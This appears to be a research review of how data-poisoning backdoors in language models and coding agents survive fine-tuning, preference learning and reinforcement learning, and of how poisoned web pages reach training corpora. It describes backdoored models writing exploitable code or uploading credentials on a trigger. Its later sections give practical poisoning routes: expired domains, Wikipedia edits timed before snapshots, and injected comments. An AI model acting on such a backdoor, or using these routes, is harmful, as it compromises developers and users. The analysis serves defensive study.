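The 92.7% and 10.5% results come from different prompts as well as different triggers. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is fairly normal. The rare trigger appeared beside unrelated jobs, such as checking files or logs. Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything from those prompts, because such a request might lead the model to produce the command even without the trigger.

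The attacker's command was plainly out of place in the rare-trigger test, where the model had a correct command to give, but it was close to a sensible answer in the natural-trigger test. This difference probably explains some of the gap, but the results don't show how much.

The natural-trigger test also lacks a useful control. For the rare trigger, Hu and colleagues ran the same prompts with a harmless identifier in its place, and at most 0.06% of responses contained the command. They don't report an equivalent control for the natural trigger, such as the same setup requests with another company's file paths. Without it, one can't tell how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the type of request.

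The largest model had learned more than a list of paths. After instruction tuning, it did almost as well on paths that weren't in any poisoned document (92.0%) as on paths it had been trained on (92.2%). A developer therefore couldn't be sure of finding the trigger by searching the training data for one suspicious string.

#### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. One form, demonstration poison, followed Zhang's approach and consisted of example conversations in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The other form was ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact, as technical documentation might. With the natural trigger and the largest model, Pass@32 was 92.7% for the prose and 3.2% for the conversations.

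Poison that states a rule survives clean post-training better than poison that demonstrates the behavior in conversations, even though the conversations look more like what the agent does in use. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations about similar tasks can easily overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something more like a belief about which command a situation calls for. Clean post-training shows the model how to use a terminal but contains nothing that would correct this belief, so the model can still apply it, even in a chat format that the poison never used.

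The paper offers this as one possible explanation, but its measurements don't establish it. If post-training had overwritten the demonstrated behaviour, the models should have shown it beforehand. But after pretraining, the demonstration models gave the command on at most 0.9% of prompts in any run. They may have learned the behaviour only for the chat templates in the poison, and the test used a different template. Testing the base models with the poison's own templates would help show whether they did. The prose documents also came in more styles (50, compared with 20), which could have helped the models generalise from them.

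Demonstrations can plant a backdoor that survives clean post-training, as Zhang's gibberish backdoor did. But almost any string of random characters counts as gibberish, while the agent had to reproduce one exact command. A model that has only loosely learned to misbehave after the trigger would still produce gibberish but not the exact command.

The attack is harder to defend against because it works with documents that state the rule in prose. A filter can search for web pages that contain chat templates and odd assistant replies, but it would have trouble distinguishing rule-stating documents from genuine technical writing.

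#### Did larger models retain more?

In the main runs with rule-stating poison, the final attack success rate rose with model size for both triggers. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also have learned the association more strongly during pretraining. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the measurements taken after pretraining are unreliable.

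*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* does separate them, and finds the opposite trend. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favoured one company over a competitor, then gave them all the same clean instruction tuning. Before tuning, the poison had roughly the same effect at every size. Afterwards, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. The poison rate was the same for all sizes but the corpus grew with the model, so the largest model kept less of the effect despite having trained on about 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

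The two findings may both be right, because the attacks differ. A preference between two companies has no trigger, so any change in how the model talks about them can disturb it, and the researchers who tested it measured small shifts in probability instead of whole responses. But the conflict is a good reason not to generalize from three model sizes and one attack to "larger models retain more".

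### How much poison did survival take?

All the strong agent results come from a poison rate of 0.1%, which is far more text than 250 documents. In Hu and colleagues' lower-rate runs, 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token corpus, or 200 tokens per document. At that average length, a rate of 0.1% comes to about 500,000 documents.

The same number of documents can therefore contain very different amounts of poisoned text. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues contained about 420,000 tokens, while 250 of Hu's much shorter documents would contain only 50,000. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned tokens, the 250-document attack should be compared with Hu's run with 2,500 documents.

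The table compares these budgets. The figures for Hu and colleagues are Pass@32 for the 4-billion-parameter model with poison that states the rule. Each of those figures except the 92.7% comes from a single seed.

| Experiment | Target behaviour | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | gibberish | not stated | 100,000 | no clear effect |
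| Souly and colleagues | gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | gibberish | not stated | 1 million | clear effect |
| Hu and colleagues, natural trigger | command | 250 | 50,000 | 0.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | command | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | command | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | command | about 500,000 | 100 million | 20.0% |
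| Hu and colleagues, natural trigger | command | about 500,000 | 100 million | 92.7% |

The 1.4% is a very small effect. The test had 1,000 prompts with 32 responses each, so 14 prompts led to the command at least once. Pass@1 was 0.07%, or about 22 of the 32,000 responses. The result is unlikely to be an accident, because the command includes a specific web address that a clean model never produced, and the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%. The 2,500 documents therefore had an effect that survived all of post-training, but the backdoor was far from dependable, and the result comes from one run.

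Chance also makes the lower rates hard to compare. Twenty times as much poison gave a slightly lower ASR (0.8%), which Hu and colleagues attribute to noise between seeds. The 20.0% came from the seed with the highest ASR of the three at that rate. The three averaged 10.5%, so the drop from 20.0% to 1.4% looks steeper than it would from a typical run.

The amount of poison also changed how often it appeared during training. The model was trained on about 120,000 batches of about 786,000 tokens each. With 500,000 poisoned documents, an average batch contained about four, and almost every update to the model included some poison. With 2,500, a poisoned document appeared about once every 50 batches. If training on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor, as it did in the Pythia runs, then at the higher rate the backdoor had hardly any time to weaken between poisoned documents. The high-rate results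 therefore may not hold when the poison is sparse.

#### The nearest thing to a fixed-count test

Hu and colleagues also trained some models on corpora matched to their size, with 15 billion tokens for the smallest model, 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the final Pass@32 was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in that order. Poison count alone doesn't explain these results, because the three figures should then have been similar. Poison rate alone doesn't either, because the smallest model, whose corpus had the highest proportion of poison, should then have had the highest Pass@32. Model size varied along with the data, so a mixture of effects is possible.

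Luck may also explain the middle model's 20.8%. Three seeds of the same size of model, trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as many poisoned documents, reached only 0.3% to 9.4%. The smaller corpus may have contributed to the higher rate, but one run per setting is too few to tell when results vary so much between seeds.

Hu and colleagues tested 250 poisoned documents with both triggers at the two smaller model sizes, and with the natural trigger at the largest. In every run, Pass@32 was zero at every stage of post-training, meaning that none of the 32 responses to any test prompt produced the command. Even with 2,500 documents, the final Pass@32 in the smaller models was between 0.0% and 0.1%.

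The models may never have learned the command, so the zeros don't show that clean post-training removes small backdoors. The results for these runs begin after instruction tuning. Testing in the agent's chat format before then would have helped little, because such tests were poor at detecting even the backdoors that later proved strong. Producing an exact command may take more poison than producing gibberish, with or without post-training.

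#### What small counts can be expected to do

A gibberish backdoor planted with around 250 documents could plausibly survive post-training. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, and Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect at 100,000 tokens but did see one at 1 million. However, Zhang and colleagues used poisoned chats, a format they chose to help the backdoor survive post-training, while Souly and colleagues used fragments of ordinary documents followed by gibberish. A backdoor learned from such fragments might carry over less well to a chat model.

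Small numbers of poisoned documents appear much less effective at making an agent issue the attacker's command. Poisoning with slightly more tokens than the 250-document attack used produced the command in fewer than one response in a thousand, and 250 of Hu's shorter documents never produced it.

The most effective combination in the agent experiments was the largest model with the natural trigger and rule-stating poison. Hu and colleagues tested it on 100 billion tokens, where 250 poisoned documents gave 0% and about 500,000 gave 92.7%. The number needed for a dependable, lasting backdoor could lie anywhere between those counts. It is also unknown whether that number stays constant as the clean pretraining data grows, because no experiment has varied the amount of clean data at a fixed model size and then measured what survives post-training.

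## Do backdoors planted in fine-tuning survive later safety training and reinforcement learning?

Poisoned instruction-tuning data reaches a model later than poisoned web pages do, but more training usually follows. The same developer may then use preference learning and reinforcement learning. Another developer may also train the finished model further, as the coding company Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on another company's model, Kimi K2.5.

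### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can outlast safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date and exploitable code when it gave the next. Another responded to a fixed marker indicating that the model was in deployment.

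The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on examples of safe behaviour, by using reinforcement learning to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, and by adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on prompts designed to provoke it. None of these methods removed the backdoors reliably, according to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With the trigger present, the models' code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so testers who used similar prompts became less likely to discover the backdoor.

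Souly and colleagues note that backdoors were more persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning removed backdoors most effectively, especially from smaller models. After reinforcement learning, one model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

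*Sleeper Agents* can't show whether a backdoor from a few hundred poisoned examples would last. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes an existing backdoor, so they installed the backdoor themselves through fine-tuning. An attacker who slips a few examples into someone else's dataset might produce a backdoor that has the same attack success rate at first but is much more fragile.

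### A coding agent with an inherited backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied what happens when a developer unknowingly trains a backdoored model into a coding agent. They used three open Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a comment in the code that the agent reads, and the target behaviour was issuing a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker.

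The researchers planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same situation twice, once with the trigger followed by the malicious command and once without the trigger followed by the normal command. That is more than twice as many as in *SilentCall*, where a similar hidden command became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. After training, all three models issued the malicious command on 100% of test prompts with the trigger.

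The developer's clean training had two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning for almost five epochs on 5,000 records of agents solving software problems. The second was 150 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO on 1,600 other software tasks. The reward was 1 for solving the task, a smaller amount for a failed solution that resembled the correct one, and 0 for submitting no solution.

| Model | ASR before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
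|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and what remained survived reinforcement learning. Throughout reinforcement learning, no model issued the command on any of the 100 matching prompts without the trigger.

Each ASR comes from 100 prompts with one response each, so one percentage point is one prompt. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30-billion model's ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Chance could explain a rise of six prompts, and the 3-billion and 7-billion models showed no change in that test. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what caused the increases and whether they would happen again.

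Much more of the backdoor survived in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. Fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, and after reinforcement learning it was 44% and 55%. The training settings were the same and the number of poisoned examples was similar (2,500), so the share that survives evidently depends on details of the data. The main results better represent an attacker who has never seen the developer's data.

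#### More of the same data, or new data

Zhan and colleagues also continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records reduced the attack success rate only from 20% to 17%, and after 800 more it was 16%. When they used 4,871 new records instead, 3,100 updates reduced it to 2%.

Training repeatedly on the same examples probably changes a model little once it has learned them, which would explain why the backdoor stopped fading. But the new records, unlike the old ones, came from agents that had failed to solve their tasks, and the run on them lasted longer than the final run on the old data. The comparison therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that fresh data matters. The researchers did not check whether training on failed attempts made the agent worse at its tasks.

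#### Was there enough reinforcement learning to matter?

It would be easy to conclude that supervised fine-tuning removes backdoors and reinforcement learning doesn't. The two stages were far from equal, however. Fine-tuning took 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, while reinforcement learning took 150 updates at a learning rate that peaked at 0.0000005. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training can move a model's parameters:

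fine-tuning: 3,000 × 0.00005 = 0.15

reinforcement learning: 150 × 0.0000005 = 0.000075

By this measure, reinforcement learning had at least 2,000 times less room to change the model. It also had little visible effect on the skill it was supposed to teach, which makes it a weak test of whether such training removes a backdoor. On a benchmark of 300 software problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 20 solved to 27, the 3-billion model stayed at 20, and the 30-billion model fell from 16 to 14.

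*Malice in Agentland*, a 2025 paper by Boisvert and colleagues, offers some support. It also applied GRPO to backdoored agents. According to Zhan and colleagues, the agents got better at their tasks, so the training did teach them something, at least in this case, but the attack success rate stayed essentially the same.

After the backdoor attack, the 30-billion-parameter model solved only 20 of the 300 problems, down from 101. A developer who knew the original model's score would have reason to reject the altered one, whether or not its backdoor would have lasted.

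These figures are for a backdoor that nobody tried to make persistent. Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker who controls the model before release can raise persistence considerably, to 76% after both stages in the 7-billion-parameter model.

### Clean preference training after a small dose of poison

In *Sleeper Agents* and the coding-agent study, the attacker trains the model. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* comes closer to testing an attacker who can only contribute training examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned some of these 4,500 examples by adding an ordinary English phrase to the request as the trigger and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer.

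Poisoning 90 examples (2% of the refusals and 0.4% of the whole dataset) was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. Souly and colleagues found counts in the same range sufficient in fine-tuning.

Clean preference learning then removed almost all of the visible effect. The researchers trained the models on Anthropic's public comparisons of more and less harmful responses, using DPO in some runs and RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in others. Either way, the ASR fell to nearly zero in all four models. In the smallest Qwen model, it was 0% after clean DPO even with 180 poisoned examples.

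This seems to conflict with *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmless answers. Several differences could explain the conflict. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into their models, and the backdoors persisted most in the larger ones. Their code backdoor was also less exposed to safety training, because learning to refuse harmful requests has little to do with writing secure code. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* made models comply with harmful requests, which the preference data discourages.

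#### When the preference data is poisoned too

The results change if the attacker can also poison the data used in the next stage. The researchers poisoned some of the preference pairs by adding the same trigger and swapping which response was marked as preferred. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model after DPO. The numbers of poisoned pairs are calculated from the reported percentages, assuming the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs.

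| Poisoned instruction examples | Poisoned preference pairs | ASR after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| up to 180 | none | 0% |
| none | about 640 | 92.8% |
| none | about 850 | 100% |
| about 22 | about 425 | 100% |
| 90 | about 210 | 60.8% |

A few poisoned instruction examples therefore reduced the number of poisoned preference pairs an attacker needed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* describes a "single-attacker illusion", in which the poison at each stage looks negligible when tested alone. That is an exaggeration for DPO, where about 640 poisoned pairs gave an attack success rate of 92.8% without any poison in the earlier stage.

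The description fits PPO much better. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's training comparisons had almost no effect by itself, and poisoning the instruction data had almost no effect when the preference data was clean. Doing both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted the backdoor even when the researchers poisoned 10% of the comparisons.

A likely reason is the obstacle that also faces poisoners of RLVR: a model that always refuses gives the poisoned reward nothing to reinforce. A model with an instruction-tuning backdoor produces harmful answers as soon as the trigger appears. (Rando and Tramèr did get a backdoor through RLHF by poisoning about 5% of the comparisons. Their models and training settings were different, and it is unclear which difference matters.)

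#### Dormant or gone?

The researchers conclude that clean preference learning deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. If so, a little more poisoned data could later reactivate the backdoor, even if a developer had measured an attack success rate of zero.

The two-stage experiments don't show that a backdoor survives clean training in hidden form. In the runs where the backdoor came back, the model went straight from poisoned instruction tuning to poisoned DPO or PPO, without any clean preference learning. Those runs show that an existing backdoor helps later poisoning take effect.

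A three-stage experiment comes closer to testing the claim, and its result suggests the opposite. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model went through poisoned instruction tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The poisoned reward model did not restore the backdoor, although combining it with poisoned instruction tuning had worked without the clean DPO stage in between. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results. A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and remained visible through the poisoned PPO stage.

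Another test used different triggers in the instruction data and the preference data. It gives slight evidence that the instruction-tuning trigger still had a small effect after DPO. A clean reward model gave the DPO-trained Llama model's answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the instruction-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger (lower scores mean more harmful answers). After PPO, the instruction-tuning trigger had no measurable effect.

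### What wears a backdoor down

Clean data doesn't have to concern the backdoor to remove it, provided there is enough. In the Llama runs where Souly and colleagues put all of the poison first, the ASR was close to zero after 100,000 ordinary instructions, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 updates. (A caption in the paper gives 32,000, which doesn't match.)

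The same quantity of clean data had almost no effect in the shuffled runs, presumably because new poisoned samples kept restoring the backdoor. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a small image classifier in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*. Clean updates weakened its backdoor, but the ASR still ended at 99.5% when half of the training participants kept adding poison.

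The fixed-count finding for fine-tuning applies to clean data mixed with the poison. Later training on clean data is a separate threat to the backdoor, and its effect depends heavily on what that data contains.

| Backdoor | Later clean training | Relation to the target behaviour | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, answering in German | about 100 German questions with English answers | contradicts it directly | below 30% |
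| Llama-3 and Qwen3, harmful answers | about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons (DPO) | contradicts it, without the trigger | near 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers | 100,000 ordinary instructions | unrelated | near 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hidden command | 5,000 coding records, almost five times over | shows normal commands in similar situations | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hidden command | 150 further steps of reinforcement learning | rewards solving coding tasks | 20% |

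About 100 examples that contradicted the behaviour achieved much of the effect that required up to 100,000 unrelated examples. The two figures come from different models and behaviours, so their ratio doesn't measure anything, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A short calculation by Zhan and colleagues helps explain the pattern. Let the backdoor loss be the model's error in producing the target behaviour when the trigger is present, so that a low loss means a strong backdoor. After one update on clean data with learning rate η, it changes by approximately

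change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (g_b · g_c)

Here g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, g_c is the gradient of the error on the clean data, and the dot is their inner product. The product is positive if the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions. If it is negative, learning the clean data weakens the backdoor. If the gradients are unrelated, the product is close to zero and the backdoor changes little.

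Training the model to answer German questions in English should give a strongly negative product, because this is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Training on ordinary instructions should give a product near zero, so removing the backdoor takes many more updates. The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so a few updates at a tiny learning rate leave a backdoor nearly intact whatever the training rewards.

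In the coding agents, the product was negative at all three model sizes before the developer's training began. The 7-billion-parameter model, which kept more of its backdoor than the other two, had the value closest to zero, but it also had the lowest backdoor loss, so the two explanations are hard to separate. The formula is accurate only for a small step because both gradients change as training continues, so it can't predict the result of thousands of updates.

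#### Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning?

The type of training seems to matter less than what it teaches and how much of it there is. In reinforcement learning, PPO on harmlessness judgements removed a backdoor almost completely, while GRPO on coding tasks left one intact. DPO removed the backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning* but barely affected the one that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining. Hu and colleagues used less than a quarter as many DPO pairs, and their data was unrelated to the target behaviour.

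As noted for Hu and colleagues' agents, reinforcement learning on clean tasks can't penalise the bad behaviour, because it doesn't appear without the trigger. This doesn't always protect a backdoor, though. In the PPO experiment, the clean prompts also lacked the trigger, yet the model's stronger tendency to refuse carried over to prompts that had it. But a coding agent rewarded for solving tasks doesn't learn a comparable tendency to refuse to upload credentials.

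#### Does more poison make a backdoor last longer?

As in the Pythia runs, a high ASR right after poisoning is a poor predictor of whether a backdoor will survive later training. One reason, in the coding-agent tests, is that the model always chose its most likely next token. A model would therefore score 100% whether it gave each token of the malicious command a probability of 60% or 99.99%, but at 99.99% it would presumably take far more clean training to correct.

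Zhan and colleagues compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that differed in backdoor strength but had roughly the same inner product. After identical clean fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 23% for the version with the weakest backdoor and 95% for the one with the strongest. However, they varied the strength directly rather than by changing the number of poisoned examples.

The available results don't show that more poisoned examples produce a stronger and more durable backdoor, though this is plausible. In the smallest Qwen model, clean DPO brought the ASR to 0% at every poison count up to 180, and training on 100,000 ordinary instructions removed Llama's backdoor at every count that Souly and colleagues tried. The coding agents kept part of their backdoor after 2,345 poisoned examples, but their later training also differed. These experiments don't identify a number of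 poisoned examples beyond which a fine-tuning backdoor reliably survives safety training, and they give no reason to expect that number, if one exists, to be close to the 90 or so that can install a backdoor.

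## Do the results carry over to frontier-scale models?

The largest model in the 250-document experiment is small by commercial standards. A common estimate of how much arithmetic a pretraining run takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training the 13-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues on 260 billion tokens took about 2 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 25,000 times as many. Even if half of those went to reinforcement learning, Grok 4's pretraining would have used more than 12,000 times as many operations as the 13-billion-parameter model. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and newer models may have used more.

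The experiment covered a wide range of training compute. Between the 600-million-parameter model and the 13-billion-parameter one, each trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compute increased about 470-fold, or a little under three orders of magnitude. The number of poisoned documents needed did not visibly rise with it. Predicting the result for Grok 4 requires extrapolating over more than four further orders of magnitude.

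If a developer used 25,000 times the compute and kept to 20 tokens per parameter, the model and the dataset would each be about 160 times larger, at 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens. Then 250 poisoned documents would make up 0.000001% of the data.

Slow growth in the number of poisoned documents needed would hardly matter to an attacker. If the number grew with the 0.2 power of the training tokens, it would have increased by a factor of 1.9 across the tested range, which the experiment could have missed because it tested only three poison counts. From there to frontier scale, it would grow by another factor of 2.8, from 250 to about 690 documents.

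The greater risk to the extrapolation is forgetting between poisoned documents, which would make the poisoned share of the data matter again. The average gap between them would grow from about a billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model to about 160 billion in the hypothetical larger run. Larger batches would reduce the forgetting, because it depends more on the number and size of the model's updates than on the number of tokens. But none of the published runs by Souly and colleagues comes near a 160-billion-token gap.

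### Larger models, same data

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat on many models, so several experiments increase the model size and keep the data fixed. They can show whether a larger model learns more from the same poisoned examples, but not whether those examples have the same effect in a larger dataset.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% (25 to 100) were poisoned, and the models trained on it for five epochs. One kind of poison taught the models to answer harmful requests, and another taught them a hostile view of a politician. The third, the only backdoor, made them write insecure code when the prompt gave a particular year.

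The researchers measured how much each model's score for the bad behaviour rose during fine-tuning, then fitted

rise in score = series effect + poison-rate effect + β × log(parameters)

A positive β means that larger models learn more from the same poison. After five passes, β was 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political bias and 0.024 for the backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger would gain an extra 0.15 on the 0-to-1 harmfulness scale. The first two results are statistically significant, but the backdoor result, which matters most here, is not (p = 0.13).

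Google's Gemma 2 was the one series in which larger versions learned less. Without it, the trend of larger models learning more is also significant for the backdoor at every stage except after the first pass. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, might explain the exception, or that the smallest Gemma 2 was unusually vulnerable. Another developer couldn't use either explanation to predict whether its own models will behave like Gemma 2.

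They also fine-tuned four commercial OpenAI models, which were among the most capable of 2024, using up to 100 poisoned examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked up the political bias almost completely, but most of the OpenAI models did not learn the code backdoor. GPT-4o mini learned it moderately when 2% of the data was poisoned.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found no clear pattern with model size. They built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters to test backdoor detection methods. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the strongest backdoor of each kind, in percent.

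| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 38 | 22 | 64 | 82 | 79 | 40 |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 70 | 96 |
| Answering in a hostile tone | 83 | 85 | 5 | 71 | 75 | 8 |
| Disparaging one person | 95 | 63 | 92 | 97 | 55 | 100 |

The hostile-tone backdoor worked in the 1-billion-parameter model but failed in the 70-billion-parameter one, even though poison usually made up 10% of the data, far more than Bowen and colleagues used. Differences between model families can't fully explain the results, because the three Llama models don't show a steady trend either.

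The failures may still reflect training settings more than model size. When Hughes and colleagues tried a stealthier way of training their backdoors, settings that suited the smaller models badly damaged the 8-billion-parameter one. An attacker who only supplies data can't adjust the settings, so a failure of this kind would also protect a real developer, but only by luck.

Earlier evidence was also mixed. Bowen and colleagues report that one attack in Wan's 2023 experiments succeeded in nearly 100% of tests on models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, but in only 40% on a model with 770 million. A second attack affected the 11-billion-parameter model least.

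None of these experiments enlarges the clean dataset along with the model. Nor do the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues, in which success rose from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on a fixed corpus of 100 billion tokens. *Sleeper Agents* also found a size effect, but it concerned how long a backdoor lasts. Frontier developers increase both, and a simple formula shows why the distinction matters. Let the number of poisoned documents needed be

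N = c × Dᵃ / Pᵇ

where D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of parameters, and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how strongly clean data dilutes the poison, and b measures how much a larger model makes up for it. Fine-tuning experiments on a fixed dataset can only tell us about b. In the main experiment of Souly and colleagues D and P grew together, so its flat result shows that a and b are about equal and leaves open whether both are zero.

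### What frontier training does differently

Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and then the exponent a matters by itself. Souly and colleagues trained on up to 40 tokens per parameter. When they quadrupled the data for their 2-billion-parameter model, the backdoor appeared after 100 to 200 poisoned documents each time, a range wide enough to hide a doubling. Since 4^0.5 = 2, a could be anything from 0 to about 0.5. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 8.5 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. For that model, a = 0.5 would raise the number of documents needed by a factor of 2.9, from 250 to about 730, while a = 0 would leave it at 250. If the formula holds that far, heavy training alone doesn't look like much of a defence in either case.

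Many large developers also add a midtraining phase of selected data, like Olmo 3's. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently through such a phase. Poison from the earlier web data would have to survive billions of clean tokens, and the German backdoor in Pythia did fade under clean training. But a poisoned page that passed for high-quality text could enter the midtraining data. Little clean pretraining would follow it, and the developer might repeat it several times. A falling learning rate would make the attack less effective, as it did for late poison in fine-tuning.

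Mixture-of-experts models are harder to predict. A router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks (the experts), so most of the parameters aren't used for any one token. If the router always sent the trigger to the same few experts, clean text might disturb the backdoor less often, and fewer poisoned documents might be enough. But if it spread the poisoned text across many experts, each would learn from less of it. It also isn't obvious whether P in the formula should count all the parameters or only the active ones. The models that Souly and colleagues pretrained were dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token, so their results don't answer these questions.

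Reinforcement learning also runs much longer for frontier models than it did in the persistence experiments, which used 200 terminal tasks in one case and 150 updates in another. Those runs were too short to show whether longer training would gradually weaken a backdoor.

### How poisoned pages get into a corpus

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main problem has always been getting chosen material into the training data, rather than the exact number of documents. An attacker therefore has to produce more documents than the attack requires in the final corpus, to allow for pages that crawlers miss or filters remove.

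*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes two weaknesses in how developers collect data. One is that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content afresh. When a domain name on the list expires, somebody else can buy it and serve different content from what the dataset's creators saw. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. For the smaller one, with 400 million images, that is 40,000 images. Text corpora more often come from stored copies of web pages, such as those in the public archive Common Crawl, and buying a domain later can't change those copies.

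The second weakness affects stored copies of sites that anyone can edit. Volunteers undo most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but an edit made just before a scheduled copy stays in that copy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the same work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which they equate to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. The 0.27% figure looks too high, since it would require Wikipedia to make up about 4% of Dolma. In the newer Dolma 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of documents. If only the number of poisoned documents matters, though, these percentages are irrelevant, because 250 articles are a tiny part of Wikipedia. The researchers who made the estimate warned the maintainers of Wikipedia and of the ten datasets they studied, and six of the ten datasets adopted checks that the downloaded content matches the original.

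#### From a web comment to a training document

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* traces a third route, from public comment sections to the finished corpus. The researchers replaced existing comments in Common Crawl pages with their own text, without posting anything on real sites, and then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

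0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which the researchers consider within reach of automated commenting.

That estimate could be far off in either direction. It counts every page without comments as a failed attempt, but an attacker could skip those pages. The success rate would then be about 4%, and 6,300 attempts would be enough. But the comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments, and more than 6 million attempts on random pages. The calculation also assumes that the developer's crawler visits the same pages as Common Crawl.

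The researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the comments using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments were not significantly more likely to survive. Online advertisements failed as a route because their content never reached the extracted text.

#### Faulty text that is already online

Some opponents of AI already publish misleading material for crawlers to collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the output of several tools that do this, including Poison Fountain, which serves text and code with deliberate errors, and Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The researchers also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, the public pretraining dataset that Hu and colleagues used.

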